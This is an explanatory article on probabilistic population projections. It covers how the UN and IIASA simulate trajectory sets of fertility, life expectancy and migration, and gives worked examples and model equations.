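# Probabilistic population projections as sets of trajectories, and what can be read from them

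## From one projected line to a set of possible futures

A population projection is a calculation of how many people will live in a country, a region or the world at future dates, usually by age and sex. The best-known example is the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the twenty-eighth edition of a series that began in 1951. It covers 237 countries or areas up to 2100.

For most of the history of the series, the projection for a country was one line on a graph, sometimes with a higher and a lower line on either side. The current central line for the world rises from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to around 10.2 billion by the end of the century, according to the United Nations (2024). A probabilistic projection gives many lines, 2,000 for each country in the UN's case, and each is a complete possible course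 of the population from now to 2100. Demographers can use these lines to estimate how likely an outcome is, which they can't do from a single line. John Wilmoth, the head of the Population Division, put the chance that world population will peak within this century at about 80 per cent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). The central line doesn't show this probability, because it could include a peak just as well if the chance were 60 or 99 per cent.

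### Births, deaths and migrants in one figure each

Only births, deaths and migration change the size of a population, and demographers sum up each of them in one figure per year.

For births the figure is the total fertility rate, or TFR: the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. To compute it, take the births to women of each age, divide by the number of women of that age, and add up the results:

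$$\text{TFR} = \sum_{a} f_a$$

where $f_a$ is the number of births in the year per woman of age $a$. If women at each of 25 ages have 0.08 births a year on average, and women at other ages have none, the TFR is 25 × 0.08 = 2.0. No actual woman lives her whole life under the rates of a single year, so the TFR is a summary of that year and may differ from the family size of any real generation. Its advantage is that it does not depend on how many young women a country happens to have. When death rates are low, a TFR of about 2.1 is replacement level, at which each generation just replaces itself in the absence of migration.

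Life expectancy at birth works the same way for deaths. It is the average length of life in an imaginary group of people who face a single year's death rates throughout their lives. Babies born that year will face the death rates of later decades as they age, so if death rates keep falling, they will live longer on average than this figure.

Net migration is immigrants minus emigrants over a period. It doesn't show how many people moved in each direction. A country with 100,000 arrivals and 90,000 departures has the same net migration as one with 10,000 arrivals and no departures. Net migration summed over all countries must be zero every year, since every emigrant from one country is an immigrant to another.

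### Moving a population forward by one year

To get from these figures to a population, the UN and most other forecasters use the cohort-component method. A cohort here is a group of people born in the same year, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The total obeys a simple accounting equation:

$$P(t+1) = P(t) + B - D + NM$$

$P(t)$ is the population on 1 January of year $t$, $B$ and $D$ are the births and deaths during that year, $NM$ is net migration, and $P(t+1)$ is the population on the following 1 January. For example, if a country of 10,000,000 people has 150,000 births, 90,000 deaths and 20,000 more immigrants than emigrants during the year, its population a year later is 10,000,000 + 150,000 − 90,000 + 20,000 = 10,080,000.

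That sum alone is not enough to project far ahead, because next year's births and deaths depend on how many people there are at each age. Demographers therefore track each age and sex separately. Suppose the country has 100,000 women aged 30 on 1 January and 100 of them die during the year, leaving 99,900. The UN adds the year's migrants at the end, on 31 December. If 300 more women in this group arrived than left, 100,200 women aged 31 begin the next year. An average of about 99,950 of the women were alive during the year, and at 0.1 births per woman they had 9,995 children. $B$ is the total number of births to women of all ages. Demographers split these births by sex using the usual ratio of boys to girls, and the babies still alive at the end of the year become the new age group 0.

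Seventy-seven such steps lead from 1 January 2024, the jump-off date of the current UN projections, to 1 January 2101.

The method dates from the 1930s, and the UN has used it for its country projections since the 1963 revision. It is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same population. The UN Population Division points out that it is not a complete projection method on its own, because someone has to project fertility, mortality and migration first. Any uncertainty about the future therefore has to enter the projection through those three inputs.

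### What a single line and its variants give

Given one path for each input, the method produces one path for the population. Demographers call this a point projection because it has a single value at each date. The UN calls its point projection the "medium scenario". It now calculates this scenario from the average of several thousand simulated paths of fertility and life expectancy, and from the median of the simulated paths of net migration (the path with half the values above it and half below).

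The UN published high and low variants alongside the medium one long before it ran any simulations, and it still does. They differ from the medium scenario only in fertility. In the high variant of the 2024 edition, the TFR is higher by 0.25 children for the first five years, 0.4 for the next five, and 0.5 from 2034 onward. In the low variant, it is lower by the same amounts. From 2034, a country with a TFR of 2.1 in the medium scenario therefore has 2.6 in the high variant and 1.6 in the low one.

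These are deterministic scenarios, meaning single projections from fixed assumptions. The high scenario, for example, shows how large the population will be if women have half a child more than in the medium scenario. A ministry can see from this how much depends on fertility, but nobody worked out how likely the extra half child was before adding it. A reader therefore cannot tell from the high line whether the population has one chance in five of going above it or one in five hundred. That chance also differs from country to country, because half a child is a larger departure in some places than in others.

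Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov (1996), reviewing the practice of the time in *Probabilistic World Population Projections Based on Expert Opinion*, observed that forecasters almost never gave the variants a probabilistic interpretation. Forecasters who commented on the matter at all warned readers not to take the high and low lines as the limits of a confidence interval.

The medium line has no probability attached either, and a population almost certainly won't follow any one line exactly. Planners need to know how far from the line it may stray, and how often, which requires treating the future population as a random variable.

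### From a number to a distribution, and from a distribution to a path

A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain and whose possible values have probabilities. In a deterministic projection, the population of Burkina Faso in 2100 is a number. In a probabilistic one it is a random variable, and its predictive distribution is the list of probabilities for all the values it might take, given the data and the model:

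$$p(Y \mid \text{data}, \text{model})$$

*The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections*, a 2015 introduction by Alkema, Gerland and colleagues, uses Burkina Faso as its worked example. The country had 15 million people in 2010. For 2100, the median of the predictive distribution was 75 million, and the 80 per cent prediction interval, the range meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value, ran from 41 to 126 million. A point projection would have given only the 75 million, without showing that the upper end of the interval is three times the lower.

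A probability from a projection always depends on the data and the model. Lutz and his co-authors collected nine projections of the population of the United States around 2065, all made around 1990 and all with 95 per cent intervals. The US Census Bureau's interval ran from 207 to 456 million, while one from a statistical analysis of past population totals ran from 551 to 836 million, so the two did not overlap. Lutz and colleagues concluded that none of the intervals was the correct one, and that no procedure frees a forecaster from making assumptions. A probability from a projection is therefore less secure than the chance of throwing a six, but still much more informative than a high variant.

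One predictive distribution per year is not quite enough. The populations of 2060 and 2061 are tied together, since most of the people are the same people, and two separate distributions contain no trace of that tie. Forecasters therefore simulate whole paths. A trajectory, or sample path, is one simulated course of a quantity through all future years:

$$y^{(i)} = \left(y^{(i)}_{2024},\; y^{(i)}_{2025},\; \dots,\; y^{(i)}_{2100}\right)$$

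A trajectory set is all the trajectories drawn from one model, numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$ and treated as equally likely. The probability of an event is the share of trajectories in which it happens. With $N = 2{,}000$, each trajectory has a weight of 1/2,000.

The easiest way to picture the set is as a table, with one row per trajectory and one column per year. For the invented country above, it might look like this, in millions of people:

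| Trajectory | 2024 | 2025 | … | 2050 | … | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.08 | … | 11.9 | … | 12.6 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 10.07 | … | 11.2 | … | 8.9 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 10.09 | … | 12.8 | … | 17.3 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 2,000 | 10.00 | 10.06 | … | 10.6 | … | 7.4 |

Each column contains 2,000 possible values for one date, which together approximate the predictive distribution for that year, and each row is one possible future from start to finish. The first column has the same value in every row because the UN's simulations leave out any uncertainty about the population size at the jump-off date.

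Each country has one such table, plus one for every age group of each sex. The row numbers have to match across tables. Row 17 for Ghana and row 17 for Togo belong to the same simulated world, and adding up row 17 over all countries gives that world's population. Total population alone takes about 36 million entries (2,000 rows × 77 years × 237 countries or areas). Splitting it by sex and by the 101 age groups that the UN publishes, from 0 to "100 and over", brings the count above seven billion.

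The UN presents a summary of its projections first, since the full set contains seven billion numbers, too many for anyone to read. But the full set is useful as input to other models. For example, a pension forecaster can run a pension model once for each trajectory and get 2,000 possible deficits that reflect the full demographic uncertainty. Adrian Raftery, the statistician who led the academic side of the UN's work, names this as one of the approach's strengths in an interview with the demographer Monica Alexander, *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024).

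### How probability entered the projections

Calls for projections with a stated uncertainty go back to the demographer Nathan Keyfitz in 1972. He later proposed estimating that uncertainty directly, by measuring the errors in past projections and expecting errors of the same size in new ones. In 1985 the statisticians Juha Alho and Bruce Spencer traced how errors in the starting population and in the predicted birth and death rates carry through the cohort-component calculation, and derived prediction intervals for the United States. Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar followed in 1994 with a method that treats vital rates as time series, which vary from year to year in a statistical pattern estimated from the past.

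That earlier work covered single countries. The first probabilistic projections for the whole world came in 1996 from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov divided the world into 13 regions and asked experts for a low, a central and a high path of fertility, mortality and migration in each. They assumed that the low and high values enclosed 90 per cent of all cases, then ran 4,000 simulations. The 95 per cent interval for world population in 2100 ran from 5.7 to 17.3 billion, with a median of 10.7 billion, and the probability that world population would never reach twice its level at the time was about two-thirds. In new projections in 2001, the same researchers put the chance that world population would stop growing before 2100 at around 85 per cent.

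Official agencies were slow to adopt probabilistic projections. A European project led by Alho and Nico Keilman produced them for countries across Europe in the 2000s, but European statistical offices mostly kept their existing methods. Raftery attributes this to forecasters not having tested their methods across countries with very different kinds of data, as an agency responsible for the whole world would have to.

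The UN's own change began in July 2004, when Thomas Buettner, then assistant director of the Population Division, sought help improving its methods. He asked Tuljapurkar, among others, and Tuljapurkar suggested Raftery, who had worked on the population dynamics of bowhead whales for the International Whaling Commission but had never formally studied demography. Raftery recalls the gist of the recommendation as "he's done it for whales, perhaps he could do it for humans". The cohort-component method is much the same for whales and humans.

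The change began with fertility. For each country, UN staff had been choosing one of five standard curves of fertility decline, some faster than others. Raftery and Leontine Alkema, then a doctoral student, replaced this choice with a statistical model that estimates each country's curve from its own record and those of other countries. Six leading demographers reviewed the method at a UN meeting in December 2009, and support was nearly unanimous.

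Even so, the UN adopted probabilistic projections gradually. For the 2010 revision, it took its central fertility projection from the new model and released the probabilistic version separately. Demographers objected that the model raised projected fertility in many places by having countries settle at around 2.1 children per woman in the long run. Raftery's group then estimated each country's long-run level from the data, and the worldwide average was 1.85, the same figure UN demographers had assumed before there was a model. According to Alexander and Raftery, free software also helped adoption, because UN staff could run the models themselves and test how much the results depended on particular choices.

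In July 2014 the UN issued its first official probabilistic population projections for all countries, up to 2100. These varied fertility and mortality but used one central path for migration, as Alkema and colleagues describe. Probabilistic projections have been part of *World Population Prospects* itself since the 2015 edition. The 2022 edition replaced five-year steps and five-year age groups with single years of time and age, and the 2024 edition was the first to apply a probabilistic model of net migration to every country.

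The results have changed along with the methods and the data. Using the 2014 projections, Alkema and her co-authors thought it unlikely that world population would stabilise this century. Ten years later, Wilmoth put the probability of a peak before 2100 at 80 per cent, and the central projection for 2100 was about 700 million lower than it had been a decade earlier.

The 2024 edition, published in July of that year, is still the current one. The UN Population Division presents it as its flagship report on a home page that also lists a publication revised in June 2026. The UN has since amended it for one country, Togo, in an interim update on 19 January 2026 that lowered the 2022 population estimate from about 9.1 million to 8.07 million. According to Togo First's *UN revises Togo population data* (2026), the UN had added a standard allowance for people the 2022 census missed, without knowing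 that Togo's statisticians had already done so. Every projected path for the country had therefore started from a population about an eighth too large. Our World in Data, on its page *Population* (2026), describes the update as revised medium-variant estimates and projections, meaning a corrected central line. The next complete revision is expected in July 2027, according to Togo First.

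## How trajectories of fertility, life expectancy and migration are drawn

The UN draws a trajectory one year at a time. For each country, it uses separate formulas for fertility, life expectancy and migration, each of which gives next year's expected value from this year's value. A computer calculates the expected value, adds a random amount, and uses the result as the starting point for the following year. Repeating this 77 times produces one path from 2024 to 2100, and new random amounts produce another. The UN estimates the formulas' unknown constants, called parameters, from the records of all countries since 1950.

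### A rate that returns to a long-run level

The simplest formula is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). The UN uses it for net migration, and for fertility in countries where the long decline from large families to small ones has ended:

$$f_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(f_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $f_t$ is the TFR in year $t$ and $\mu$ is its long-run level. The persistence $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of this year's distance from $\mu$ that remains next year on average. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

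Suppose a hypothetical country has a TFR of 1.3, a long-run level of 1.6, a persistence of 0.9 and yearly noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected TFR next year is 1.6 + 0.9 × (1.3 − 1.6) = 1.33. If the computer draws noise of +0.08, the TFR in this path is 1.41. The expected TFR for the following year is then 1.6 + 0.9 × (1.41 − 1.6) = 1.43, and a draw of −0.12 lowers it to 1.31. After two years, this path is close to its starting value, but another could already be near 1.6.

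The average over very many such paths has a simple form. After $h$ years it is

$$E[f_{t+h}] = \mu + \rho^{h}(f_t - \mu)$$

which for ten years gives 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.50. About a third of the original gap of 0.3 remains. The standard deviation around that average is

$$\text{SD}(f_{t+h}) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^{2h}}{1-\rho^{2}}}$$

The standard deviation of the paths is 0.10 after one year and about 0.215 after ten, and it never exceeds 0.1/√(1 − 0.81), or about 0.23. After ten years, 80 per cent of the paths lie between about 1.22 and 1.77. The spread levels off because each year's return towards 1.6 removes part of the old noise while new noise is added.

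### Fertility during the transition

A process that returns to a fixed level can't describe a country where women still have five children on average and the number is falling. Demographers call this long fall the fertility transition. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes its typical course. The TFR starts between 4 and 8 and declines slowly at first. The decline is fastest about halfway through, then slows, and stops some time after the TFR has passed below 2.1. Because countries have gone through the transition at very different dates, the UN makes the expected yearly fall depend on the current TFR, not the calendar year.

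The function for that fall is a double logistic. Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, set out the yearly version. With the constants that Raftery and colleagues use, it is

$$g(f) = \frac{d}{1+\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\ln 9}{\Delta_3}\left(f-\Delta_4-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_3\right)\right)} \;-\; \frac{d}{1+\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\ln 9}{\Delta_1}\left(f-\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Delta_i+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1\right)\right)}$$

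Each fraction is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to $d$ as the TFR increases, one at low TFRs and the other at high TFRs. Their difference is close to zero at both ends of the TFR range and close to $d$, the maximum yearly decline, in the middle. The four $\Delta$s divide the range into intervals and so determine where the decline speeds up and slows down.

Take an invented country with $d$ = 0.15 and $\Delta$s of 1, 2, 2 and 1.5. They add up to 6.5, the TFR at which the decline gets going:

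| TFR now | Expected fall over the next year |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.015 |
| 5.5 | 0.135 |
| 4.5 | 0.148 |
| 3.5 | 0.135 |
| 2.5 | 0.075 |
| 1.5 | 0.015 |

The fall grows from a tenth to nine-tenths of its maximum while the TFR drops by $\Delta_1$ = 1 child. It stays near the maximum while the TFR drops by another $\Delta_2$ = 2 children, then shrinks back to a tenth of the maximum as the TFR drops by a further $\Delta_3$ = 2 children, to $\Delta_4$ = 1.5.

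No country follows its curve exactly, so the model adds a random distortion:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - g(f_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

The distortion has a mean of zero. Its standard deviation is largest at one particular TFR and declines linearly on either side.

The model originally worked in five-year steps. When Liu and colleagues fitted it to yearly data, they found that distortions in neighbouring years were strongly correlated, at about 0.7 in some major countries. A year in which fertility fell faster than the curve predicts tended to be followed by another. They therefore added an option under which each distortion carries over a share $\phi$ of the previous one, so that $\varepsilon_t$ has a mean of $\phi\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$ instead of zero. Over a long forecast with $\phi$ = 0.7, the standard deviation of the summed distortions is about 2.4 times what it would be if distortions of the same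 size were independent.

### When the decline ends

The UN considers a country to have completed the fertility transition once the five-year average of its TFR has fallen below 2 and then risen twice in a row. The UN Population Division counted 39 countries or areas that had done so by 2023, including China, Germany, Japan and the United States. South Korea is not among them, so the model still places it in the transition despite its very low fertility.

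In each simulated path, the fertility decline ends at a different date and TFR, and the path then follows the AR(1) process. For the older version with a common long-run level of 2.1, Raftery and colleagues estimated a persistence of 0.89 and noise of 0.10 per five-year step from only 54 five-year periods in 21 countries. The 2024 edition uses country-specific long-run levels, for which the UN Population Division gives an average across the 39 countries of 1.62 children per woman in 2100, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.33 to 1.85. The model therefore assumes that fertility will recover in countries now well below this level. The UN also sets by hand an upper limit of 2.1 on the worldwide mean of the long-run levels and a lower limit of 0.5 children per woman on every path.

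### Estimating the parameters

A country's own record often covers only part of the curve. If the TFR has fallen only from 7 to 6, the record has no data on how the decline will slow near 2. In the five-year version of the model, even a country far along in its transition had at most 12 data points from which to estimate five parameters.

The UN's solution is a Bayesian hierarchical model, in which each country has its own parameters but they all come from one worldwide distribution:

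$$\theta_c \sim h(\cdot \mid \psi), \qquad \psi \sim \pi(\cdot)$$

The vector $\theta_c$ contains the five parameters of country $c$. The worldwide distribution $h$ has its own parameters $\psi$, such as the average across countries of the fastest fall in fertility, and how much countries differ from that average. The distribution $\pi$ expresses what the forecaster assumes about $\psi$ before looking at the data, and is usually very wide. The data from all countries then determine which values of $\psi$ and of each $\theta_c$ are probable. A long, clear record largely determines a country's parameters. For a country at the start of its transition, the estimates come mainly from what happened elsewhere at similar levels of fertility. Parameters for places with fewer than 90,000 inhabitants are estimated in the same way, but data from these places are not used to estimate the worldwide distribution.

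There is no formula for the resulting probabilities, so the UN samples from them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm that moves step by step through possible combinations of parameter values and reaches each one roughly in proportion to its probability given the data. The UN makes ten runs of 25,000 steps, which gives 250,000 curves for each country. It discards the first 2,000 steps of each run because they still depend on the run's starting point.

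To draw one fertility trajectory for a country still in the transition, the computer then does the following:

1. It takes one sampled set of parameters, along with one possible version of the country's past fertility.
2. It starts from the TFR of 2023 in that version.
3. It subtracts the expected fall for that TFR and adds a random distortion, which gives the TFR of 2024.
4. It repeats this year after year until the transition ends in this path, and continues to 2100 with the AR(1) process.

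The UN draws 2,000 paths this way and keeps them all. A separate adjustment makes countries' paths move together more than they would under the model alone.

### Uncertainty about past fertility

The "possible version" of past fertility in the first step is a recent addition. The original model treated the UN's estimates of past TFRs as exact. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, point out that this is reasonable for about 80 countries that have long registered births reliably. In the other 120 or so, the estimates come from censuses and surveys, which often give conflicting results.

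Liu and Raftery's main example is Nigeria, which has no such registration system and had a TFR of about 5.7 in 2015. They estimated the typical error of each kind of source by comparing its estimates with the UN's own figures. Direct estimates from birth histories in the Demographic and Health Surveys, a large international programme, were off by about 0.4 children, and indirect estimates from UNICEF's household surveys by nearly 1.4.

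They then added a layer to the model for these errors. If $y$ is the TFR according to one source and $f$ is the true TFR,

$$y \sim N(f + \delta,\; \rho_s^2)$$

where $\delta$ is the bias of that source and $\rho_s$ is the size of its random error. (This $\rho_s$ has nothing to do with the persistence $\rho$.) The true TFR of each past period is now one more unknown to estimate, and the sampling produces many possible histories. Each future trajectory starts from the end of one of them, so the paths already differ at the start. They may even differ on whether the transition is over.

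To test the change, Liu and Raftery fitted both versions to data up to 2005 and predicted the TFR of 201 countries for 2005–2010 and 2010–2015. The older version's 80 per cent intervals contained 74.0 per cent of the outcomes, and its 95 per cent intervals contained 86.7 per cent. With the extra layer, the figures were 79.6 and 94.5 per cent. The central predictions hardly changed, and their average error fell only from 0.250 to 0.242 children. So the older intervals had been too narrow, mostly because they left out uncertainty about past fertility. But the test covers only ten years, and it relies on the UN's estimates being correct on average. If those estimates all err in the same direction for some country, the new intervals will be off-centre too.

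The UN has included this uncertainty since its 2022 edition, but only for fertility. Every trajectory still has the same starting population and the same past mortality and migration.

### Life expectancy, women first

For life expectancy the UN begins with women. The model resembles the one for the fertility transition, except that the yearly change is a gain:

$$\ell_{t+1} = \ell_t + g(\ell_t) + e_t$$

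$\ell_t$ is female life expectancy in year $t$, $g(\ell_t)$ is the expected gain at that level and $e_t$ is random noise. The model is a random walk with drift. Each year's change is added to the previous year's life expectancy, and the drift $g$ raises the path over time. Unlike an AR(1) process, it has no long-run level to return to. If the drift were constant and the noise were independent from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.2 years, the standard deviation across trajectories would grow with the square root of time, reaching 0.2 × √77, or about 1.8 years, by 2100.

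The expected gain is again a double-logistic function, this time with six parameters:

$$g(\ell) = \frac{k}{1+\exp\!\left(-\frac{A_1(\ell-\Delta_1-A_2\Delta_2)}{\Delta_2}\right)} + \frac{z-k}{1+\exp\!\left(-\frac{A_1(\ell-\Delta_1-\Delta_2-\Delta_3-A_2\Delta_4)}{\Delta_4}\right)}$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are fixed constants. Gains are small where life expectancy is very low, and grow towards a maximum of about $k$ as hygiene, nutrition and vaccination reduce child deaths, because each child saved adds many years to the average. Later gains come mostly from treating the diseases of old age, which adds fewer years per life saved, and the yearly gain settles at $z$.

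For countries where people already live long, $z$ largely determines the result for 2100, and the UN restricts it heavily. The 2014 version allowed at most 1.15 years per five-year period, or 0.23 a year. Raftery and colleagues based this ceiling on the highest national life expectancy at each date, which had risen almost in a straight line for 170 years. The current ceiling is 0.1326 a year, which the UN chose so that the median long-run gain would be about 0.125. It based that figure on the highest age at death among women in countries such as Sweden and Norway, which has risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970. The UN Population Division reasons that the average length of life cannot rise faster than the maximum forever. Over 77 years, a gain of 0.125 a year adds 9.6 years of life, while 0.23 a year adds 17.7. The trajectories therefore leave little room for life expectancy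 to keep rising at its historical record pace, because a judgement about the limits of ageing is built into the simulation.

The UN left the pandemic years out of the estimation and assumed that life expectancy was back on its earlier course by 2024. It uses an extended model, which accounts for HIV prevalence and treatment, for 60 countries or areas where prevalence among adult men or women has reached 1 per cent at some time since 1980. It assumes that prevalence will fall to about a tenth of its 2023 level by 2100. For some other countries, UN staff overrode the standard result because it looked too high or too low.

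### The gap between women and men

If the UN projected men separately, it would get many paths in which women's lives lengthen quickly while men's hardly change. In reality, the two life expectancies move closely together. The UN therefore projects the gap and subtracts it. Raftery and colleagues give the equation for the gap $G$ as

$$G_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ell_{1950} + \beta_2 G_t + \beta_3 \ell_t + \beta_4 \max(\ell_t - 75,\, 0) + \epsilon_t$$

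where $\ell_{1950}$ stands for female life expectancy in the early 1950s. The gap depends on its own previous value and on the current life expectancy of women. On average it widens until women live to about 75 and narrows after that. The term with $\beta_4$ produces the change of direction, since it is zero below 75. Above about 86 years, beyond nearly all experience so far, the UN holds the gap constant apart from noise.

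The model draws the noise $\epsilon_t$ from a t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. This choice allows for wars, which kill far more men than women, and for the very large gaps between female and male life expectancy in some past years. The current version keeps the gap (female minus male) between −1 and 18 years.

The estimation yields 800,000 curves for each country, from ten runs of 80,000 steps. The UN selects curves at regular intervals from these to calculate 10,000 paths of female life expectancy, and pairs each path with a simulated path of the gap between female and male life expectancy. If female life expectancy is 85 in a given year and the gap is 4.5 years, male life expectancy is 80.5. The central mortality assumption comes from all 10,000 paths, but the population simulations use only 2,000 for each sex, to match the 2,000 paths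 of fertility. Using more paths makes the average steadier without changing the width of the distribution.

### Migration

Net migration can change size or direction within a year or two, and some demographers have thought it close to unpredictable. Before 2024 the UN mostly assumed that current rates would continue for some decades and that net migration would eventually fall to zero. Azose and Raftery (2013), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration Rates*, found a weakness in this approach. In 2005–2010, 46 per cent of countries were gaining migrants after losing them in 1955–1960, or the reverse, but the UN's projections at the time contained no such switch before 2100.

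Their alternative, which the UN adopted in adapted form for the 2024 edition, is an AR(1) process for the yearly net migration rate $r$, in migrants per 1,000 inhabitants:

$$r_{t+1} = \mu_c + \phi_c\,(r_t - \mu_c) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma_c^2)$$

Each country $c$ has its own long-run rate $\mu_c$, persistence $\phi_c$ and noise $\sigma_c$, so intervals are wider for countries whose migration rates have varied more in the past. As with fertility, these parameters come from worldwide distributions. The model uses rates because the number of migrants varies more in large countries simply because of their size. Noise can carry a trajectory across zero, so countries switch between net immigration and net emigration about as often as they have in the past. Azose and Raftery tested the model on periods they had left out of the estimation. Its median was closer to the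 outcome than projections that assumed unchanged rates or used a "gravity" model, which predicts migration from the population sizes of a country and the rest of the world.

The UN draws 2,000 paths of the migration rate for each country. It corrects some of them by hand, for instance where a recent war had driven out many refugees. It also caps cumulative migration into six Gulf states so that their populations do not grow without limit.

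One problem remains. The computer draws each country's noise separately, so in any given year the migrants of one simulated world will not add up to zero. Azose and Raftery remove the excess from all countries in proportion to their populations. If $y_c$ is the number of net migrants drawn for country $c$ and $n_c$ is its population,

$$y_c^{*} = y_c - \frac{n_c}{\sum_j n_j}\sum_j y_j$$

In a hypothetical world of three countries with 50, 30 and 20 million people, one trajectory gives net migration of +300,000, −100,000 and −50,000 in some year. These add up to +150,000, but the total should be zero because everyone who enters one country leaves another. The largest country has half the world's population, so its net migration falls by half the excess, or 75,000, to +225,000. The others fall by 45,000 and 30,000, to −145,000 and −80,000, which brings the total to zero.

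The UN balances migration for every year of every trajectory, in three rounds. It balances most countries among themselves, then a group of 12 that send or receive large numbers of temporary workers, and finally all countries together. In the second round, it offsets excess arrivals in the Gulf mainly by adjusting migration for the group's most populous countries, such as India, Indonesia and Pakistan. Balancing requires population sizes, which depend on migration, so the UN first runs the whole population projection once with unbalanced migration and uses the resulting populations to balance it.

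Balancing makes each country's migration depend on that of the others, since more arrivals in one mean fewer in the others. It also changes each country's distribution, though Azose and Raftery found that the changes were minor. The medium scenario needs its own further correction because the country medians it uses do not generally add up to zero.

### Yearly noise and uncertain parameters

All three models produce spread in two ways. The computer draws noise afresh every year, but it draws the parameters once per path and keeps them to the end. In one path for Nigeria the fertility decline may be inherently fast, and in another inherently slow. The law of total variance separates the two contributions:

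$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{yearly noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{uncertain parameters}}$$

$Y$ is the future quantity, such as the TFR in 2050, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The noise term is the variance of $Y$ among paths that share the same parameters, averaged over the parameter values. The parameter term measures how much the mean of $Y$ varies between sets of parameters.

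The earlier example had no parameter term, because the long-run level was exactly 1.6. Suppose now that the forecaster is unsure of it and gives it a standard deviation of 0.15. The numbers are again illustrative:

| Years ahead | Expected TFR | SD from noise | SD from the uncertain long-run level | Total SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.215 | 0.098 | 0.236 |
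| 50 | 1.60 | 0.229 | 0.149 | 0.274 |

The variances add, so each total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of squares. The uncertain long-run level accounts for 2 per cent of the variance next year, when the TFR has barely begun to move towards it, and 30 per cent after 50 years. Fixing the long-run level at its best estimate of 1.6 in every path would therefore give nearly the right interval for next year but too narrow an interval for 2075.

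### Why persistence widens the population intervals

The population of 2075 depends on all the births between now and then, so the average TFR over those years matters more than the TFR in any single year. Random year-to-year deviations mostly cancel out in that average, but deviations that last for decades do not.

If the TFR varied independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.23, its average over 50 years would have a standard deviation of 0.23/√50, or about 0.03. With a persistence of 0.9 and the same long-run spread, the figure is about 0.12, nearly four times as much. If the number of women of childbearing age stayed the same, the uncertainty in total births would be about 8 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The TFR intervals for a distant year would look the same in both cases. The real effect on population is larger still because the number of women also changes, as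 extra girls born in the 2030s have children in the 2060s.

A deviation in a parameter is the most persistent kind, because the parameter never changes within a path. Uncertainty about the long-run level adds a standard deviation of about 0.12 to the 50-year average TFR, as much as all the yearly noise. It therefore accounts for about half the variance of that average, but only 30 per cent of the variance of the TFR in the fiftieth year. A model that gets the yearly ups and downs of fertility right but understates their persistence, or treats its parameters as known, can thus have good intervals for the TFR but much too narrow ones for population.

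### Spread set by experts

The IIASA simulations of 2001 also consist of 2,000 runs, but the forecasters set their spread by argument instead of estimating it. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, 2003) explains the design. The forecasters used earlier reviews of the evidence to choose a central path for each region and a standard deviation around it for each year. The simulation then had to produce random deviations $\varepsilon_t$ with exactly those standard deviations and a suitable degree of persistence.

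They used a moving average for this. Each year has its own random shock $u_t$, and the deviation in a given year is a scaled sum of the latest 31 shocks:

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\text{SD}(\varepsilon_t)}{\sqrt{31}}\sum_{i=0}^{30} u_{t-i}$$

In the moving average, the deviations of two neighbouring years share 30 of their 31 shocks, so their correlation is around 0.96. Deviations ten years apart share 21 shocks and have a correlation of 0.68, close to the 0.66 of an AR(1) process with a persistence of 0.96. At 31 years apart, the moving average deviations share no shocks and their correlation is zero, while the AR(1) correlation is still 0.28.

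Sanderson and colleagues consider neither form more correct, and report that the two give very similar distributions when the settings are comparable. They preferred the moving average because its formula contains the standard deviation itself, so an expert's opinion about the range of future fertility can be entered directly. They acknowledge that the data needed to estimate either form for world regions did not exist.

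The experts also had to decide how strongly deviations are correlated across regions. The simulations assume a correlation of 0.7 between different regions' fertility deviations in the same year, 0.9 between their mortality deviations, and none between fertility and mortality within a region. These choices largely determine the width of the world intervals. If 13 regions of equal size varied independently, their average would vary only 28 per cent as much as a single region. With a correlation of 0.7 it would vary 85 per cent as much, and with 0.9, 95 per cent.

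Expert judgement can allow for a break with the past that no statistical model of past rates would include. But nobody can check the experts' standard deviation against data in advance, and another group of experts might have chosen one 50% larger.

### Spread estimated from one country's past

Lee and Tuljapurkar's 1994 forecast for the United States summarizes death rates at all ages in one index, which follows a random walk with drift, and birth rates at all ages in another, which follows an autoregressive process. The typical size of the yearly noise, and so the spread of the trajectories, comes from how far American rates departed from these patterns in the past. Lee and Tuljapurkar fixed the long-run average of fertility in advance instead of estimating it from the data.

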